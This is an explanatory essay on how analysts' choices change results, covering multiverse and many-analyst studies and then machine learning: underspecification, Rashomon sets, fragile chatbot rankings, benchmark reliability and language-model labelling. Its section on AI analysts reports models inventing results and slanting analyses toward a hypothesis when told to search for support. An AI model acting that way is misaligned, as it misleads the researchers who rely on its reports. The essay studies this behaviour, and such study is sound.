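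Shuffling is appropriate only if any case could have received any treatment. This was true of the résumés, because the researchers assigned the names at random. It is less clear for hurricanes, since Atlantic storms had only women's names from 1953 to 1978. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend resampling methods instead. These methods can account for sampling error, but not for a confounder that every specification omits.

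### Red cards and immigration

Both methods are limited to the alternatives that one team thinks of. Studies with many analysts avoid this limit by giving separate teams the same data and question. Jan Magnus and Mary Morgan organized an early experiment of this kind in econometrics in 1997.

The best-known example is a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues. They asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, or 31 percent higher odds of a red card for dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained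 much of the variation in the estimates.

Nate Breznau and colleagues found more disagreement in a 2022 study. They asked 73 teams to use international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams estimated more than 1,200 models. About 25 percent of the models showed a significant negative effect, 17 percent a significant positive one, and the rest no significant effect. The teams drew 89 conclusions, with some teams drawing more than one. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in the teams' work, but more than 95 percent of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

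Maya Mathur and colleagues replied that nearly all the effects were small. If a true effect is close to zero, minor changes can easily move an estimate across zero, so a count of significant results makes the disagreement look larger than it is. This criticism of the counts is fair, but a reader who saw only one team's paper would still have reached one of three different conclusions.

The evidence about why analysts disagree also depends somewhat on how it is analysed. Breznau and colleagues reported that the teams' beliefs barely predicted their results, but Breznau and George Borjas later reanalysed the experiment and found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social policies than teams that opposed it.

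### Which stage of the work causes the disagreement?

Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams estimate the same effect three times, with less freedom each time. The teams estimated how much DACA, a 2012 American program for some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children, changed the probability that eligible people worked full-time. Participants were mostly economists with doctorates, and each received $2,000 and authorship for finishing.

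In the first stage, teams could choose almost any method. In the second, the organizers told them which groups of people to compare. In the third, the organizers also gave them a cleaned dataset. The table gives unweighted results, with effects in percentage points.

| Stage | Median effect | Middle half of effects | Middle half of sample sizes | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 3.0 | 1.4 to 5.1 | 61,600 to 356,787 | 78% |
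| Shared design | 3.2 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 60% |
| Shared design and cleaned data | 5.0 | 3.1 to 5.8 | 17,379 to 17,382 | 64% |

The shared design did not make the estimates converge. The instructions defined the treated group exactly, but at most about a third of the teams reproduced it. Many of the differences were small, such as including people who had arrived at age 16 when the rule required arrival before age 16. Others were plain mistakes. Four teams selected non-veterans where the instructions specified veterans, probably because they misread the survey's numerical codes. Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get estimates closer to those of the third stage.

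With cleaned data, the interquartile range of the estimates fell from 4.3 points to 2.7. This suggests that data preparation, which journal referees seldom see, causes much of the disagreement. But the fall in overall variance was not statistically significant, partly because a few estimates were still extreme. Even in the third stage, estimates ranged from −81 to 65 points.

The choice of control variables made little difference to the average estimate, even though teams submitted 333 different sets of controls across the three stages and 64 percent of submissions used a set that nobody else chose. The functional form of the controls, such as whether age entered as a straight line or as separate categories, mattered more. Huntington-Klein and colleagues warn that this pattern may be specific to their question. They also found no clear effect of peer review or experience, although teams did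 not have to revise their work in response to reviews.

### Reanalysing published studies

A study with many analysts covers only one question, and its organizers may have picked one that invites disagreement. Two larger projects examined published papers across whole fields.

Abel Brodeur and a large group of colleagues checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals, and first circulated their results in 2024. More than 85 percent of the papers were fully reproducible with the original data and code. About a quarter contained coding errors beyond minor problems such as missing software packages. The group then ran 5,511 reanalyses with changed assumptions or data, about 70 percent of which confirmed the original result. Results held up less often when the group changed the sample or the outcome variable than when it added new data.

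In a 2026 study, Balazs Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and had at least five analysts test it independently on the original data. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect, and 57 percent came within 0.2. But 74 percent reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found an effect in the opposite direction.

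Some of this disagreement probably comes from selection in the original papers. If journals favour significant results, the published estimate will often be larger than the one a typical analyst would find. But reanalysts can also be selective. Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that people who repeat a study have enough freedom to make a sound result appear to fail, and that preregistration does not adequately prevent this. Assigning several independent analysts to each claim, as Aczel and colleagues did, makes it harder for one person's preferences to decide the outcome.

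### Are all the paths equally defensible?

In 2021, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad made the main objection to counting specifications. They distinguished between choices whose options are equally good, choices where one option is better, and choices where nobody knows whether one is better. Only the first kind clearly belongs in a multiverse. If analysts include options that are worse, or that answer a different question, they can obscure a real effect and still appear thorough.

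A multiverse runs every combination of options, so the number of unsound analyses grows quickly with the number of decisions. If five decisions each have one sound option and one unsound one, only one of the 32 combinations is sound throughout. A control that the cause affects, like leaf area on the farm, would make half the analyses unsound in any multiverse that treated it as optional.

Steegen et al. had anticipated part of this objection, writing that variation across options is uninformative when one option is clearly the best, and that the list of options is a matter of judgment. In their second study, one definition of the fertile days made most of the religiosity results significant, while another made almost none significant. A reader with a good reason to prefer one definition can ignore the results from the others. Simonsohn and colleagues similarly say that only an expert can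 draw up the list, and that experts will draw up different ones. They are wary of treating controls as interchangeable, because adding a control often changes the meaning of an estimate, whereas changing the rule for outliers usually does not.

These replies work if readers examine the pattern of results, but not if they see only a headline such as "42 percent of specifications were significant". That percentage depends on how many options the analyst happened to list for each decision. Classifying the decisions as Del Giudice and Gangestad suggest would help, but many would probably be uncertain. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide to the method, observes that analytic choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory.

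Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl raised a similar objection to the red-card study in 2021. They argued that its question was vague and that the teams had answered several different ones. Some may have estimated the total difference in red cards by skin tone, while others tried to isolate referees' bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl specified a single question, the estimates varied much less.

The DACA study partly tested this explanation. Specifying the comparison did not reduce the spread of estimates, so vagueness was not the only cause. But the median estimate rose from 3.0 to 5.0 points once everyone analyzed the same people, which suggests that many earlier estimates were for a different group than the organizers intended.

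### How large is the whimsy?

The DACA study allows a rough estimate of how much uncertainty comes from what Leamer called whimsical choices. The middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 3.7 points, which would imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points if the estimates followed a bell curve. The median standard error that teams reported in the first stage was 0.7 points, so the disagreement between teams was about four times as large as the uncertainty a typical team reported.

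In the third stage, the same calculation gives a spread of 2.0 points and a median standard error of 1.8. The teams' choices still mattered about as much as sampling error, even though every team had the same cleaned data. The ratio of spread to standard error fell partly because smaller samples raised the standard errors, and Huntington-Klein and colleagues caution against reading too much into such comparisons. Some of the first-stage spread also came from teams studying different groups of people.

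Leamer's joke about breakfast has some support. The correlation between a team's first and second estimates was only about 0.2, and between its second and third it was 0.08. The task changed between stages, so these low correlations don't prove that teams chose at random, but they suggest that fixed habits or convictions were not the main cause of the teams' disagreements.

Leamer's stronger claim, that minor changes often reverse a conclusion, has less support. At least three-quarters of the first-stage DACA estimates were positive, no team found a significant bias in favour of dark-skinned players, and only 2 percent of the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Reversals were common in the immigration study, where the effects were close to zero. Defensible choices seem to change an estimate's size and significance much more often than its direction.

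In both Roodman's tests and the DACA study, the choice of controls, Leamer's main concern, mattered less than other decisions, especially whom to include and how to prepare the data. Bounds over every combination of controls would have missed most of the variation in results, and no list of defensible specifications would have included the coding error that selected the wrong veterans.

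## Where does the same fragility appear in machine learning?

In machine learning, a computer does much of the searching that economists once did by hand. A developer supplies examples, such as photographs with labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The developer then measures the model's accuracy on held-out data, examples from the same source that the algorithm did not use. Economists have rarely had such a direct check on their models. But a model that passes this check can still depend on arbitrary choices, and so can a ranking of models or a study that uses a model as a research tool. Some researchers who study this problem borrow from econometrics, while others describe it in their own terms.

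### Fifty copies of one model

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It occurs when many trained models do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. Their review of earlier work draws mostly on computer science and doesn't mention Leamer, but their simplest example is a failure of identification, which Sims had complained about in large economic models.

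The example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts reveal this rate but not β and D separately. If infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, all three rows of this table fit the data equally well:

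| β | D | Growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 day | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 days | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 20 days | 0.2 | 48% |

D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, and the forecast depended on the value of D at which the algorithm started its search. Misspecification did not cause this, because the equations were exactly right. Data on how long patients stay infectious would show which value of D to use.

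They found the same thing in much larger models when they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary parts of training. They then tested the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, on computer-degraded photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the copies |
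|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the degraded ones, so a developer could not have used it to pick the best copy.

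However, average accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, a gap far larger than the differences between copies. The copies shared most of the failure, and retraining with new seeds reveals only the part that varies. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the available photographs, so every copy that scored well would probably have used them, much as a thousand regressions can all omit the same confounder.

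Another example from D'Amour and colleagues is closer to the growth regressions. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, much as bad economic policies tended to in Levine and Renelt's data, so a model that predicts a trait from genes usually includes only one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they included. The models were about equally accurate for the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but their accuracy varied much more for other people in the same database. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

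### Whose prediction depends on the choice?

When a model makes predictions about people, the choice between equally accurate models can decide what happens to someone. Computer scientists call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as every model f in a chosen class for which

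error of f ≤ error of a reference model + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. If models in the set give the same person different predictions, the problem has predictive multiplicity. A common measure is ambiguity, which *Data as a Lever* (2025) defines as the share of test cases that can receive conflicting predictions from two models in the set.

Ambiguity can overstate how much models disagree. Suppose ten models each make 10 mistakes on the same 100 people, and no two are wrong about the same person. Everyone then receives one wrong prediction and nine right ones, so ambiguity is 100 percent. But any two of the models agree about 80 people, and a majority vote would be right about everyone. Like the original extreme bounds, ambiguity is affected as much by one differing model as by a hundred.

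Recent measurements of ambiguity, the share of cases on which models of similar accuracy give conflicting predictions, vary a great deal. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) changed the random elements of training and found ambiguity as high as about 50 percent. A larger Rashomon set (the set of models with similar accuracy) did not always have more ambiguity.

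Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, reported a less worrying result. They studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they found many models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across demographic groups. These models had different coefficients but often gave the same person the same prediction, and their average agreement was well above the lowest level mathematically possible. The models were simple scoring rules in which a worse record could never lower the predicted risk, and this restriction may have helped keep the predictions similar.

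Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This removes the arbitrariness, but it also reflects a judgment that overstating an inmate's risk is worse than understating it. An official who worried more about releasing dangerous people might prefer to use the highest estimate.

According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research also found that disagreement among models was greatest in borderline cases and disproportionately common among members of minority groups. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small number of varied models could closely approximate the ambiguity in a set of about 2 million, so checking for disagreement need not require much computation.

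### A range over models that fit

The machine learning method closest to extreme bounds is the hacking interval, from Coker, Rudin and King's *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018). The interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of a result that a reasonable researcher could have obtained. Coker, Rudin and King cite a 2010 article by Leamer and describe one version of their method, in which the researcher lists the acceptable choices, as a form of sensitivity analysis. The other version allows any model whose error on the data is at most a chosen amount above the minimum, so the interval is the range of the result over a Rashomon set.

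For a coefficient in an ordinary regression, the second version has a simple formula. If r is the percentage by which the sum of squared errors may exceed its minimum, the interval is

b ± se × √(r × df)

where b is the estimate, se is its standard error and df is the degrees of freedom. On the farm with 100 plots, where the full regression gives fertilizer a coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.141, a tolerance of 5 percent gives a range of about 0.18 to 0.82. The range first includes zero when the tolerance reaches about 12.5 percent, which is a kind of breakdown point.

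The farmer's extreme bounds were wider, at −0.21 and 1.21, because they came from regressions with twice the squared error of the full regression. A hacking interval excludes those regressions but allows any coefficients that fit nearly as well as the best ones, including some that no choice of controls would produce. Leamer and Leonard's restricted bounds exclude both the poorly fitting regressions and the coefficients that no choice of controls would produce.

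McAleer and Pagan's complaint about repackaged statistics also applies to hacking intervals. With a tolerance of about 4 percent, the hacking interval on 100 plots is the same as an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval. With a million plots, the confidence interval has almost no width, but the hacking interval still runs from 0.18 to 0.82 at a tolerance of 5 percent, which someone has to choose.

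Coker and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score used in bail and parole decisions in the United States. They trained a standard classifier to predict who would reoffend within two years and allowed a tolerance of 5 percent. For 75 percent of the defendants with a low COMPAS score of 3, and 67 percent of those with a high score of 8, some models within that tolerance predicted reoffending and others did not.

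The models were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. Of the 428 people with a score of 8, every acceptable model predicted that 121 would not reoffend, but 94 of those 121 did. Coker and colleagues suspected that their data left out part of these people's criminal histories. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) enlarges the Rashomon set to allow for unmeasured variables, but the researcher has to assume a limit on the models' error rather than get it from the data.

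### Two votes out of 57,477

Developers and customers often compare chatbots using public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, people submit a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site then gives each model a score that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how many votes they had to remove to change which model ranked first. They used the method that Broderick and colleagues had applied to microcredit trials, and Broderick is a coauthor of both papers. This links their work directly to econometrics, although they do not cite Leamer.

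| Ranking | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena (searching the web) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

In the two votes in the first row, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Dropping these votes moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Rankings based on votes from people and rankings based on votes from AI judges were about equally fragile.

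The leader changed so easily because the top two scores were almost equal. Basketball rankings are also fragile, but that doesn't make the games meaningless, and a reader can still trust that the first-place model is better than the one in 43rd. MT-bench was much more stable, perhaps because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. The models in this vote dataset are now several generations old, but the test took under three minutes on a personal computer, so any site could report the result with its current rankings.

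### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score can also depend on the wording of the questions, random variation between runs and the model's settings. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model answered every question six times.

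The main measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four versions four times. The model actually answers every version six times, and one mistake in those 24 answers cuts its credit for the family to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six runs avoid the mistake.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
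| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and averaged 86 percent on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time. It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. On average across the study's 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

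Wording mattered in a similar way. The variants were about as hard as the originals overall, but when one of the 12 best models failed any of the four versions in a family, it usually failed only one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three. A test using only that variant would have made the models look much less capable.

Shortening the reasoning time reversed the ranking of two models. With the longest reasoning time, GPT-6.2 Astra got 92 percent of the families right and the older GPT-6 Astra got 83 percent. With a short reasoning time, the newer model lost at least 18 points and the older one only 2.5. By contrast, counting refusals and unfinished answers as correct changed the order of only three pairs of neighbouring models.

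These scores probably understate reliability on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. A typical person answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly but, unlike the models, did not have to answer each version four times.

Claims that a system is fair are sensitive to similar choices. In *One Model Many Scores* (2023), Simson and colleagues studied these choices using multiverse analysis, a method borrowed from psychology, on a model that predicted public health care coverage. Different choices about how to evaluate the model led to very different fairness scores for the same predictions.

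Suppose a model errs on 90 of 900 people in a large group, 10 of 80 in a small one and 8 of 20 in a very small one. If the evaluator leaves out the smallest group because it has so few people, the gap between the highest and lowest error rates is 2.5 percentage points. Merging the two smaller groups makes it 8 points, and keeping all three separate makes it 30. Each choice has a reasonable defence, so a developer could pick the one that makes the model look fair. Publishing the results for every choice makes that harder.

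### Labels from a language model

Social scientists increasingly use language models to turn text into data. To find out whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right on economics than Labour ones, a researcher can ask a model to label every sentence, then run a regression on the labels. The choice of language model and the wording of the instructions become part of the specification.

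In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of model and prompt wording affects a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 language models and several wordings, producing 13 million labels. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. They relate the problem to p-hacking, the search for a significant result, but here the search happens while the researcher is still creating the data.

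A reasonable choice of model and wording led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses with the best models and about 50 percent with the smallest. In most of these errors, the labels failed to show a real effect. Across tasks, the risk ranged from about 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some ways of classifying ideology.

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could reach wrong conclusions much more often. Where human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a significant effect 94 percent of the time. Where human labels showed a real effect, some combination reversed its sign in 68 percent of cases. These figures resemble extreme bounds because one bad combination is enough. They should concern a reader who suspects the researcher, while an honest researcher should worry about the 31 percent, which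 is an average over reasonable choices.

Some of the 31 percent reflects the cutoff at 5 percent significance. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the estimates hardly differ. Error rates came close to 70 percent for results near the cutoff. But the cutoff can't explain the reversals of sign.

Careful wording of the instructions did little to prevent errors. Of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could account for, the type of task explained 21 percent, the model's labelling accuracy 8 percent, and the instructions less than 1 percent. Newer models probably label more accurately than the ones they tested, but the small share for accuracy suggests that better accuracy alone will not solve the problem.

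Human labels helped more. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, false positives fell to about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed the two without a correction. However, such a small sample misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

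### Thousands of AI analysts

Language models can now run an entire analysis, so researchers can repeat the many-analyst studies without recruiting dozens of teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with four language models. Its review of earlier work cites the human studies and econometric research on differences between analysts, but not Leamer.

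They used three datasets: the red-card data from the 29-team study, an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. Each AI analyst received a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, then chose its own controls, sample and method. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results.

The analyses that passed still disagreed. For the election surveys, the question was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely, and the estimates ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues had fixed the quantity to estimate, so the disagreement can't be explained by a vague question, which was Auspurg and Brüderl's objection to the original red-card study.

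Bertran and colleagues also changed the analyst's attitude while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do with people. Some instructions described the hypothesis as implausible, while others urged the analyst to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second kind of instruction than with the first, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from models told to search for support, compared with less than a quarter of the others, but the analyses that passed still leaned in the direction of their instructions.

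*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports more stable results. In 20 runs, two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked on the immigration question that had divided 73 human teams. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications as the human analysts, but both agents' estimates stayed close to the human consensus. Telling the agents to adopt an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not the average estimate or the final verdicts. According to the paper, there is more danger in the step from estimates to a verdict, where a rule has to turn many numbers into one claim.

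The two studies are compatible. An opinion alone had little effect in either, and the large shifts came from instructions to search for a result. This is specification search as Leamer described it, but it takes much less work, and every analysis comes with a tidy report. An honest researcher can use the same tools to publish all the analyses.

The resulting spread still depends on who designs the exercise. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes another project from the same year that gave AI analysts a fixed list of seven kinds of choice and treated their selections as a probability distribution. This invites Leamer's objection to Sala-i-Martin's averages, that such a collection is not a random sample of anything. *ForkSCOPE* also notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their analysts' work did not fit their prepared list, and that one unlisted choice could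 change a conclusion, so Leamer would have said the list's horizon was too narrow.

### What held-out data can check

Machine learning has one advantage over the econometrics of 1983, which is that a developer can try thousands of models, choose one and then measure its accuracy on new examples. The search does not bias this measurement as long as the new examples played no part in it. If stepwise regression builds a model from pure noise, the model will predict poorly on new data. A macroeconomist with thirty annual observations can set aside very few of them for such a test.

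Held-out data, however, can't test a causal claim. In the leaf-area example, the true effect of fertilizer is 1.5, but the regression predicts yields much better when it includes leaf area, on new plots as well as old ones. With a 5 percent tolerance, the fertilizer coefficient in the Rashomon set ranges from about −0.82 to −0.18, so every model in the set predicts well and has the wrong sign for the effect of adding fertilizer. A randomized trial would reveal this error even though a larger test set would not.

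Ordinary held-out data can't show how a model will behave under new conditions, because they come from the same conditions as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests on deliberately different examples. They trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics, and the copies varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital with such a camera can run the same check before using the model, but it can't run the check for cameras that don't exist yet.

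Research uses of AI also differ in whether errors can be checked against known answers. A social scientist can ask people to label a few hundred sentences and measure how often the language model is wrong. Researchers have no such check for whether immigration reduces support for social policies. Even if a thousand AI analysts agreed, they could all share a bias that comes from the survey.
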